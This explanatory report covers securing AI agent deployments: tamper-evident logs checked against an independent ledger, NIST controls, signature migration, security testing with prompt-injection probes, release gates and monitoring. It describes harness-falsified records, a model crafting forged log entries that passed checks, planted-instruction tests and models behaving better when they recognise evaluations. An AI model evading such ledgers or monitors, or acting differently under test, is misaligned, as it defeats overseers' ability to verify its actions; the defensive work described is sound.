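Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the difference on aider, a coding agent. An agent's harness is the software that runs it, passes messages between the model and its tools, and writes the record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's record and then made the harness falsify the record during runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

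A second record, called a ledger, exposed all 28. A separate process that the harness can't control writes the ledger. It records the harness's traffic with the model through a proxy, and it logs every program started and every file changed on the machine. The harness can't avoid either form of recording. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appears only in the harness's record was fabricated or rewritten.

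The same comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, replies were missing from the log for this reason or one similar reason.

Readers can miss altered records, so careful reading doesn't replace a tamper-evident ledger. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked models and people to spot the altered copies. The model that best distinguished altered copies from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones.

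The ledger did much better. In one test the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. That number fell to one only after they had seen the records and added more exceptions. A later test is more convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began. In that test the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 clean records.

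Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record passed. A one-line change to the rules stopped this, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from another harness.

Both recording points were necessary. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the ledger, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the same false result. The log of programs revealed all 11 false results because it had recorded the test program's own exit code. The ledger still can't check the content of the last tool output in a run, because that output never goes back to the model. The tasks lasted seven minutes or less, so the false-alarm rate on a system that runs for months is unknown.

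### Why the second record needs an independent writer

Zhao and colleagues give a general argument for a second writer. In their example, a firm's agent emails documents and has a signed, chained log that passes verification. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

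The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In the first, the agent sent only approved emails. In the second, it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, down to the signatures and fingerprints, so no test of that log can tell them apart. An external anchor doesn't help, because the anchored values are identical too. A record that the agent doesn't write can differ between the two. One unapproved email in that record is enough to disprove the claim that a person approves every email. To support the claim, the firm needs a record made at a point that every email has to pass through.

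The proof assumes that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of the team being checked. A mail gateway run by another department is enough if the concern is a faulty agent or a dishonest team. A customer who distrusts the whole company needs a record kept by an outside party, because the same directors control both departments. Model suppliers can sometimes provide one. Dai and colleagues retrieved a supplier's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their ledger byte for byte. This evidence is not available to customers with zero-retention contracts.

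For the sales clerk's assistant, existing systems already write most of the records needed for comparison.

| Event in the assistant's log | Independent record | What a missing entry may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model server's log, or the supplier's bill | A caller bypassed the gateway |
| Document retrieval | Retrieval database's query log | Someone read contracts without the assistant |
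| Email sent | Mail gateway | The email left by an unlogged path |
| Approval | Authorisation server | A click in the chat window had no permission behind it |

A daily job can compare each pair in both directions by correlation identifier, allowing a few minutes' difference for events near midnight. The assistant should have its own mail account, which removes one of the three explanations for the fourth email. Each component should also number its entries and write one every minute, even when idle, so that a missing number shows a lost entry and a minute without an entry shows that the logger has stopped.

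A log may miss some events that no other record covers. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder captured every expected model call and MCP tool call in ten test scenarios, but only 65% of the kinds of evidence those scenarios were meant to produce. Before relying on a log, a company should run a few known actions through the system and check that each one appears in the log.

### NIST controls and key custody

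SP 800-53 covers log integrity in three controls and their enhancements.

| Control | What it asks for | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AU-08, time stamps | Times in UTC, or with a known offset from it, to a precision the organisation sets | All |
| AU-09, protection of audit information | Protection of logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion, and an alert when someone detects any of these | All |
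| AU-09(02) | Copies on a physically different system | High |
| AU-09(03) | Cryptographic protection | High |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, did a particular thing | High |

NIST does not include write-once media, AU-09(01), in any of its baselines. An operator should add AU-09(02) and AU-09(03) for any agent that acts outside the company, whatever the system's rating, since both cost little compared with running the model.

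A chain fixes the order of entries but not their times, because each timestamp depends on the clock of the machine that wrote it. Anchors can set an earliest and latest time for an entry. A timestamped root shows that everything under it existed by that time. If the logger then writes the timestamp into the log, every later entry must be newer. With an anchor every minute, an auditor can date an entry to within about a minute without trusting the company's clock.

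A signed log alone does not satisfy AU-10, because the logger's signature shows that the logger recorded an approval, not that the named person gave it. A MAC is weaker still, since anyone who can check it can also create it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature from the approver over the specific action. For example, the clerk's manager could approve an email with a hardware security key, and the signature would cover the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint.

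All of this depends on who holds the signing key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it. Ali and colleagues say a real deployment needs a key in separate hardware or a managed secret store, a separate signing service, a checker who can't sign, and a written procedure for replacing and revoking keys. Their own release keeps a development key in the same process as the software it is used to vouch for. The signing service should accept only log roots and refuse a second root for the same batch, so an intruder on the gateway can't use it to sign an alternative history. The checker should also get the public key directly from its owner, because a forger can supply their own key with a forged log.

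### Replacing signature algorithms

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they don't name the affected algorithms, but they say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

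*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the discovery new and valid and said it concerns algorithms in use, but wouldn't name them. Gongora, in *Digital security*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who said AI companies had briefed him, went further and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. This is one executive's advice, not an official list, but log operators should follow it because replacing a signature algorithm early takes little effort, even if the old one turns out to be sound.

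Most log signatures use elliptic curves or RSA. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 uses Ed25519 and Agent Flight Recorder's blockchain transactions use ECDSA, which are both elliptic-curve schemes, while CloudTrail signs its digest files with RSA. Anyone who worked out a private key could forge a log with valid signatures and any dates they chose.

Hash chains and Merkle trees depend on hash functions instead. The announcement doesn't specifically say that SHA-256 is unaffected, but it is indirectly reassuring. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, makes signatures entirely out of hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If the standards are unaffected, probably no one can change an existing entry and keep its fingerprint. This doesn't rule out collisions, where a dishonest operator prepares two entries in advance with the same fingerprint, because SLH-DSA stays secure even if collisions are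 possible.

An operator can replace the signatures in four steps.

The first is an inventory. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists digital signatures among the items the NSA told owners of national security systems on 2 December to catalogue. For a log, the inventory should cover the signing key, the timestamping service, the cloud provider's digests, the account that submits anchors, and every program that checks them.

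Next, the operator should protect its existing log entries. Once signatures can be forged, an old signature is good evidence only if something else shows that it existed before then. The operator can compute a new Merkle root over the whole log with SHA-384 or SHA-512, sign it with a post-quantum algorithm, and give copies to an auditor and a customer. This single signature covers years of entries. A root that an auditor filed last year remains useful even if RSA is broken, because the auditor's files show when it existed.

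The third step is to sign new roots with the new algorithm. According to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*, the NSA specifies ML-DSA-87 for signatures in national security systems. Its signatures take 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Signing one root a minute would add less than 7 MB a day, while signing each of six million daily records would add 28 GB, several times the size of the records.

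ML-DSA may also need replacing, because it relies on lattice problems and on 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on such problems. MeriTalk reports that experts consider the attack far short of breaking the standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes another AI-assisted attack, which significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet used in production. Operators outside national security could add SLH-DSA as a second signature. It is slow and its signatures start at 7,856 bytes, but neither matters when signing one root a minute, and it relies on hash functions, which the log already depends on.

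The last step is to make it easy to change algorithms later, which is called cryptographic agility. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats this as part of the move to post-quantum algorithms. The signed data should include the algorithm's name and the key's identifier. The checking program should have its own list of accepted algorithms with dates, because otherwise a forger could label a false root with a broken algorithm. During the changeover, the logger signs each root with both the old and new algorithms, and the checker requires both signatures. After a fixed date, the checker rejects any new root that has only the old signature. The company should keep the old public keys for as long as it keeps the logs they signed, with a record of when it re-signed the history.

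## Security testing before release

Tests before release can show an operator whether the protections described so far (a firewall, a patched server and a log with an independent second record) work on the system that users will get. Mistakes are still easy to fix at that stage.

Under SP 800-53's CA-02, control assessments, testing starts with a written plan that lists the controls to test, the procedures, the test environment and the people involved. *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, gives the control's current wording. It requires the authorising official, the senior person who accepts the system's risk for the agency, to approve the plan before testing starts. A private company can also approve its plan in advance, which makes it harder for a project team to drop a test it expects to fail.

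The plan also has to state what the company wants to learn. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft (AI 200-2) open for comment until 6 October, gives a method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) instead of a list of tests that every system must pass. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the framework's four stages: articulate and organise; define and construct; apply and measure; and synthesise and interrogate.

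For the sales clerk's assistant, the first stage might produce the objective "nobody outside the company can make the assistant send them a contract". The tester should count the test emails that reach the mail gateway. A team that started from a ready-made benchmark would probably count how often the model refuses suspicious requests, which is easier but doesn't show whether a contract was sent to an outsider. Zhao and colleagues quote the draft's statement that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets".

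### Five layers of tests

| Layer | Who runs it | What it finds | Evidence it leaves | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and exposure scan | Operations team, at every deployment | Open ports, missing logins, default keys | Dated results for every address | RA-05 vulnerability scanning |
| Dependency scan | Build system, daily | Published flaws in packages, drivers and container images | Component list with versions and open flaws | RA-05; SA-11 developer testing |
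| Penetration test of the service and its APIs | People who did not build it | Access to other users' data, injection, flaws that combine | Report with the requests that reproduce each finding | CA-08 penetration testing; SA-11(05) |
| Adversarial tests of the model | Testers with AI and security skills | Prompt injection, data leakage, extraction | Every attack and result, with exact versions | CA-08; SA-11(05) |
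| Log drill | A tester and the staff who watch alerts | Attacks that leave no record or raise no alarm | The tester's own list, matched against the log | SI-04(09) testing of monitoring tools |

Scans can run constantly, but they detect only flaws that someone has already described. A dependency scan would have missed the Ollama memory flaw for the 68 days before it had a public record. Penetration testers imitate an attacker by hand and with tools, and Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing* says they need demonstrable skill in network, operating-system or application security. STIG Viewer's *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team* defines independent testers as people with no conflict of interest in building, running or managing the system. A small company could hire such a tester for the first release, then have two of its own teams test each other's systems.

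Few testers cover both conventional software and models. A literature review cited in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) found no paper in which a conventional red team, a group that simulates attackers, had exploited an AI component, and none in which an AI red team reported scanning or vulnerability analysis. Published papers are a skewed sample of what testers do, since commercial reports are usually confidential, but a buyer should still ask a testing firm whether it has tested conventional software, models or both. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* argues that AI testers should build on four decades of software testing.

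US federal agencies have to run only some of these layers. RA-05 is in all three baselines, SA-11 is in the moderate and high baselines, and CA-08 is only in the high baseline. NIST's overlay outline assumes the moderate baseline, which is why it proposes adding CA-08. SA-11 requires the system's developer to test it and produce evidence of the results, so a company that buys an assistant can use the same wording in its contract. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, SP 800-218A) extends NIST's general framework for secure software to AI. NIST intends it for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and buyers. Readers also need the general framework, which includes a practice, PO.4, for defining the criteria for security checks.

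A company can set the depth of testing by its target level in OWASP's AISVS. The standard does not assign test layers to levels, but a workable reading is that a level 1 internal tool would need both scans, a login check on every function and a short set of injection tests. A level 2 system would need all five layers, and a level 3 system would need outside testers with weeks to test it. OWASP also publishes a wiki with audit steps for each requirement. Test reports, like contracts, should include the version when they cite a requirement, in the format v1.0-C9.4.3.

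### Moltbook and Lilli

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder said AI had written all of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers browsing the site as ordinary visitors found a database key in the code the site sends to every browser. The database service, Supabase, is designed for this key to be public and relies on row-level security, rules about which rows each user may see, to protect the data. Moltbook had not set any of these rules, so anyone could read 1.5 million agents' API tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages, some of which contained users' OpenAI keys.

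The missing test was to request each table using the public key, without logging in. A correctly configured database returns an error or an empty list. Someone who knows Supabase could test every table this way in an hour.

Moltbook's repair also shows why a tester should recheck more than the reported fault. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook's team secured three tables 83 minutes later and four more after that. Visitors could still edit any post, which Wiz proved by changing one. A third fix stopped this, and Wiz then found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. The fourth and last fix came just under three hours after the report. Listing every table and testing read and write access separately would have found all of these faults at once. The third fix also stopped Wiz from changing the post back, so tests that write data should run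 on a copy of the system.

Lilli is the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that on 28 February 2026 its autonomous testing agent found Lilli's API documentation on the public internet. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which an API accepts requests, and 22 of them needed no login. One of these copied field names from the request straight into a database command, which allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker's text runs as part of the command. The agent gained read and write access to the production database within two hours.

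CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages that its agent could reach. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. It also says an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true, since CodeWall describes what its agent could reach and says it limited what it read. CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so its larger claims deserve some caution.

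The missing test for Lilli was to request every documented endpoint without a login. With 200 endpoints, a script needs 200 requests, and another 200 with an ordinary user's login would show which functions ignore permissions. CodeWall says that Lilli had been in production for more than two years and that McKinsey's scanners had found nothing. ZAP, a free scanner from OWASP, also missed the SQL injection, so McKinsey would have needed a skilled tester to find that flaw. It is not publicly known whether McKinsey had ever commissioned a penetration test.

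Neither flaw was in a model. A security director quoted by The Stack called Lilli's faults "classic AppSec failures that just happened to reach an AI system". But Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an intruder could have changed the advice thousands of consultants received. DeepSeek's open log database, the best-known case of 2025, would have taken even less effort to find, because an external port scan would have been enough.

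### Testing the model and its data

To test for prompt injection, testers start with a collection of known attacks and adapt them to the system. One source is OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, which has separate test cases for direct injection (AITG-APP-01) and indirect injection (AITG-APP-02), according to Hacker Noob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1*. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends pairing every attack with an automatic way to detect success and sending it through the same interface as real traffic, so that the test includes the filters.

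In one of OWASP's examples, the tester asks for John's phone number and counts any series of digits as a leak, a rule that would also flag an order number. It is better to plant a unique false phone number in a record the tester should not be able to read, then search the answers for exactly that number. If no search pattern can recognise a harmful answer, a person or another model has to judge it, and the test report should state how often that judge is wrong.

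To test the clerk's assistant, the tester would plant an instruction in a contract and load the contract through the normal route. The tester would then check whether a realistic question retrieves the contract, whether the model requests an email to the tester's address, whether the tool software accepts the request, and whether the message reaches the mail gateway. If the question doesn't retrieve the contract, the test provides no evidence about the model. OWASP suggests also planting the instruction in documents that rank low in the search, because some search systems reorder results in unexpected ways.

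The tester can test two of these parts without the model. The tester queries the retrieval database directly with two clerks' logins and checks that each clerk gets only their own customers' contracts. OWASP treats retrieving an unauthorised passage as a failure even if the model later declines to use it. The tester also sends the mail tool a request to email a forbidden recipient and checks that the tool rejects it. These controls follow fixed rules, so getting past one of them once proves a fault without any statistics.

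Extraction means copying a model's behaviour through many queries, or recovering its training data. If the company runs a model with public weights, copying it is no loss, and testing should concentrate on any private data the company used to adapt it. Otherwise, the tester can run a script with one login until the daily token cap stops it, then repeat with ten logins to see whether the cap on total use works. System prompts leak often, so the tester should simply check whether the prompt contains anything the company would mind publishing.

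Testers need to pair every set of attacks with a matching set of ordinary requests. Otherwise, a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score, even though it makes the assistant useless.

### The log drill

In the last layer, a tester attacks the system and then checks whether the company noticed. Suppose the tester makes 50 attempts over a week, including planted instructions, requests for another clerk's contracts and a burst of queries. The tester records the time, login and method of each attempt. The staff on duty know that a drill is due but not when. Afterwards, the tester looks for each attempt in the log. If the log holds all 50 with the right user and tool arguments, but only 41 raised an alarm and staff acted on 12, then logging works but the company has too few staff or too few useful alarms.

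The drill should include attacks on the log. OWASP recommends verifying that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its own records. CodeWall claims that changing a system prompt in a database like Lilli's would leave no trail, so the tester should make such a change in the test copy and see whether anyone asks about it.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester tries 300 attacks on the model and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

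(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

The test is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 1%. A quick approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attempts. An attacker who tries 100 times against a system with a 1% rate succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Attacks tried, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
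|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |

The bound is a worst case that the test could not exclude, and the real rate may be far lower. Three details can make the bound too optimistic. If the 300 attempts were 30 different prompts sent ten times each, and each prompt nearly always or nearly never works, the test had only 30 independent attempts and the bound is 9.5%. If the judge recognises only 80% of successful attacks, the bound rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. If each attempt was a single message, the result is weak evidence about long conversations, because OWASP warns that resistance on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

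A test result cannot be interpreted without the number of attempts. If no attacks succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 attempts, but only 0.015% after 20,000. Fortune (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests, did not give the number of items in an internal hallucination benchmark.

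The calculation assumes that an attacker's attempts resemble the tester's and that each has the same chance of success. Real attackers choose their next attempt after seeing how the last one failed. Suppose an attacker starts with a success rate of 0.1% and learns enough to double it after every 20 attempts. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 46%, compared with 9.5% if the rate stays at 0.1%. Once a prompt works, the attacker can reuse or sell it, and the success rate for everyone who has it may be close to 100%. If the model's weights are open, the attacker can practise on a private copy, and the company's log won't record any of those attempts, including the failed ones.

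More attempts from the same list only measure the old attacks more precisely, so the tester has to adapt as well. In an adaptive test, a skilled person gets a fixed amount of time, access to the system's responses and permission to change tactics. The tester then reports how long the first success took, or that none came within, for example, five days. This measures effort and doesn't give a success rate. For attacks with severe consequences, OWASP gives little credit to a system that only takes more effort to break, because tools for varying attacks are widely available. The safest response to a small but uncertain success rate is to ensure that a manipulated model still cannot email an unapproved address.

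### The release gate and its waivers

A release gate is a set of test results that a system must reach before it goes into use. The company should write it when it approves the test plan. For the clerk's assistant it might look like this, with thresholds that are only examples:

| Release stops if | Who may waive it |
|---|---|
| Any address except the gateway answers from outside, or any function works without a login | Nobody |
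| One user can read or change another's data | Nobody |
| The mail tool accepts a forbidden recipient | Nobody |
| Any of 300 planted instructions gets a contract to the mail gateway | Nobody |
| The model requests a forbidden email in more than 3 of the 300 | Head of sales and head of security, for 30 days |
| A component has a known flaw that is past its patch deadline | Head of security, for 14 days, with a stopgap in place |
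| More than 2% of ordinary requests fail | Head of sales |
| An attack in the drill is missing from the log | Nobody |
| Fewer than 90% of the drill's attacks raise an alarm | Head of security, for 30 days |

The rows without a waiver concern harm to customers or the loss of evidence needed to investigate it. These faults can't be waived because customers have no part in the decision and each fault has a clear fix. A missing result should also stop the release, because counting an unrun test as passed would reward teams for skipping it.

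A waiver should state the finding, the reason, the temporary protection, who signs it and its end date. The person who would answer for the harm should sign it. Here that is the head of sales, with the head of security's agreement, and never the project manager whose deadline the waiver saves. In a US agency, the authorising official accepts the remaining risk under CA-06, and the open faults go into a dated plan of action under CA-05. When a waiver expires, the company should switch off the affected feature unless someone signs again. The gate should also let urgent security updates through if they make no failing result worse.

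A team can pass a release gate by repeating the test until it gets a clean result. If the true success rate of attacks is 1%, a run of 300 comes back clean about 5% of the time. A team that runs the test ten times and submits its best result has about a 40% chance of a clean one. The two Stanford researchers raised a similar suspicion about AI companies re-running evaluations under different conditions. Every run should therefore count, and a team should be allowed to repeat the test only after a documented change. A strict gate also stops some good systems. If the true rate is 0.1%, a run of 300 attacks comes back clean only 74% of the time, which is why the example requires a clean run only from the mail tool and allows the model a few mistakes.

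Marks points out that the NIST draft uses Goodhart's law, under which a measure that becomes a target can stop being a good measure. A team that sees the attack list can write a filter for just those attacks. To reduce this risk, the tester should withhold some attacks and replace them after each release.

### When to test again

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Adversarial tests, ordinary requests, log drill |
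| New system prompt or filter | Adversarial tests, ordinary requests |
| New tool or document source | Penetration test of the new part, adversarial tests, log drill |
| New supplier or route | Exposure scan, adversarial tests, canary test for leaks |
| New server or package version | Both scans, login check on every function |
| Repair of a finding | The failed test and every similar function |
| No change for three months | All layers, with new attacks |

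Newer models are not always harder to attack. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol in November 2026. In the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance decline. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. A company that had tested the previous version would have learned little about the new one.

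Suppliers can change the model behind a general name without telling customers. The company should request an exact version if it can. Otherwise, it can set an alarm for new values in the log field that records which model answered, and run the tests when one appears. CM-04 in SP 800-53 covers the general duty to analyze the impact of changes, and its enhancement CM-04(01) calls for a separate test environment. OWASP says the test should use the same versions, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as production. Building the test and production environments from the same configuration files, with invented data in the test copy, meets both recommendations.

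### Why test results understate the risk

Testers have days to find weaknesses that attackers can look for over years, and a test copy usually holds fewer documents and connections than the real system. Language models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, a critical commentator, notes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in its September change log that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

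The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from an experiment on an older model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed this awareness in about 13% of cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising fake scenarios, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases misaligned behaviour, such as deception, became more frequent. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of the improvement over them.

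According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the model might be less aware of being tested or might only show that awareness less often.

This research concerns deception and similar behaviour, and it is less clear how far it applies to prompt injection. A model that picks up signs of a test may be less likely to follow a planted instruction than it would be in normal use, but nobody has measured how much this affects a company's own tests. A high rate of manipulated answers can, on the other hand, overstate the danger to the whole system, because a planted instruction that fools the model may do no harm if the mail tool refuses the address.

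Testers can make the model less likely to recognize a test by using realistic names, documents and email addresses and leaving the word "test" out of everything it reads. They should also vary the attacks' wording, since models may have seen the public attack collections in training. Recognition does not affect the login checks or the direct requests to the mail tool, because these don't involve a model.

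## Monitoring a model in use and protecting the monitoring tools

Tests before release show how a system behaves at one moment. After release, attacks continue, and users, documents and suppliers' models change. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends regularly monitoring and auditing the requests that people and programs send to a model in use. Most signs of trouble appear in the logs and telemetry, but staff have to find them among a very large number of ordinary requests.

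### Signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal | What it may mean | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed logins, or a login from a new place | Password guessing, or a stolen login | An expired password, or a business trip |
| One user's token use far above normal | A stolen key that someone is using or reselling | A month-end report |
| Many near-identical prompts | Someone copying the model, or hunting for wording that gets past a filter | A batch job that processes invoices |
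| Filter hits | Prompt injection or probing | A nurse asking about overdoses |
| A tool call or outbound connection that the task doesn't need | A planted instruction, or an intruder on the server | A new feature |
| A changed hash of a model file, system prompt or settings file | Tampering | A release that nobody recorded |
| A sudden shift in answer length, language or refusals | A swapped model or a poisoned document | A supplier's update |
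| A missing entry number, or a logger that goes quiet | Someone deleting records, or a crashed monitor | A restart |

Some signals, such as input and output token counts, are more useful in combination. In the sample log record, the clerk's assistant read 3,120 tokens and wrote 64. A call that reads 50 tokens and writes 4,000 probably didn't come from the assistant, because its system prompt and documents take up more than 50 tokens. Someone may be using the assistant's key as a free chatbot. The March 2026 draft of AISVS, in *Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*, includes an alert for unusual ratios of output to input tokens.

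The keyed hash in the log record finds only exact repeats. To find near-identical prompts, the gateway can hash every run of three consecutive words. Two 20-word prompts that differ by one word in the middle have 18 runs each and share 15, which is 71% of the 21 distinct runs between them. Unrelated prompts share almost none. Short runs are easy to guess if someone steals the key, but the gateway needs to keep these hashes for only about a day. An attacker copying the model can avoid detection by having another model reword every prompt, so the token caps are still the stronger protection.

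To notice a shift in output, the operator can ask the model the same 50 questions every hour and compare the answers with earlier ones. This distinguishes a change in the model from a change in what users ask.

### Rules, baselines and classifiers

Rules are fixed conditions written in advance, and they work well when normal use never meets them. For example, if the model server isn't allowed to connect to any outside address, any attempt to do so should trigger an alert. A model file whose hash isn't on the approved list should also trigger one.

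Rules about failed logins are weaker, since many attackers never fail one. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) covers 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware that the security company Elastic investigated. Attackers logged in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. An hourly check for odd logins would usually be too late.

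An attacker can also guess a password without causing failed logins on the server. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can restart the machine and replace its firmware. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 of these controllers on the public internet, and that 24,650 of them gave out a value derived from the password before login. An attacker can test guesses against that value on their own hardware, then log in on the first try. The remedy is to take the controller off the internet.

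A statistical baseline records what is usual for a user or machine and flags departures from it, so it can catch some attackers who stay below a fixed limit. According to The Hacker News' *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* (2025), the miners on hijacked Ray clusters held processor use to about 60%. An alert threshold of 90% would have missed them, but a baseline would flag 60% use at night on a machine that is normally idle then.

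One weakness of baselines is that the readings may be false. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes attackers who entered through an exposed Ray agent and replaced the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to read a graphics processor's state. Software on the infected machine can't be trusted to reveal the mining, but a power meter in the rack can show it, because mining uses electricity whatever the library reports. The cloud bill and the provider's network records are other sources outside the machine.

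A baseline's other weakness is that outsiders can influence the data it learns from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rate. An attacker falsely reports that safe libraries fail and a malicious one succeeds, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests checking whether one customer supplies most of the data behind a statistic, and whether the number of events sent matches the number received.

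An AI classifier scores text by its likely meaning, so it can recognise attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but its results depend on how the text is presented to it. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 attacks in cloud logs and tested whether the filters that cloud providers sell would detect them. Microsoft's Azure filter detected one and Google's detected none, although the filters recognised the same attacks when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. The sample is small, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9%. Even so, an operator should pass each log field to the classifier separately, which adds little overhead.

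Detectors of this kind do not identify a skilled attacker who behaves like the account's owner. Elastic documented intruders who ran commands through Claude Code and the ChatGPT desktop application on computers they had already broken into. Mike Nichols of Elastic says the agent's activity then "looks exactly like the employee who installed it". Limits on what the employee's agent may do still apply when an intruder uses it.

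### One real attack in every hundred alerts

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of hostile requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. Each day it will flag 95 hostile requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, so 0.9% of the 10,094 alerts staff receive will be real.

The general formula, for *N* requests, *h* hostile ones, a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*, is

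share of alerts that are real = *hc* / (*hc* + (*N* − *h*)*f*).

Checking every alert at three minutes each would take 505 hours a day, or the full working day of 63 people. Staff would stop reading them. For half the alerts to be real at the same catch rate, the detector could falsely flag only about one in 10,500 ordinary requests. The false-alarm rate is therefore the most important number here, and a supplier who advertises only "95% detection" has left it out.

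The table compares some remedies. The figures for the stricter threshold and the second signal are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Method | Alerts a day | Real ones | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 10,094 | 95 requests | 0.9% |
| A stricter threshold: catches 70%, false alarms on 0.1% | 1,070 | 70 requests | 6.5% |
| Alert only if an independent second signal agrees: catches 80%, false alarms on 2% | 276 | 76 requests | 28% |
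| The same, but half the first detector's false alarms also set off the second | 5,076 | 76 requests | 1.5% |
| Alert on any account with five or more flags in a day | 7 | 4 accounts | 57% |

The second signal helps greatly only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two filters that both react to the word "password" will raise false alarms on the same messages. A text filter is better paired with a signal that doesn't depend on the text, such as a request to email an unapproved address. Requiring both signals to agree also raises the number of missed attacks from 5 to 24.

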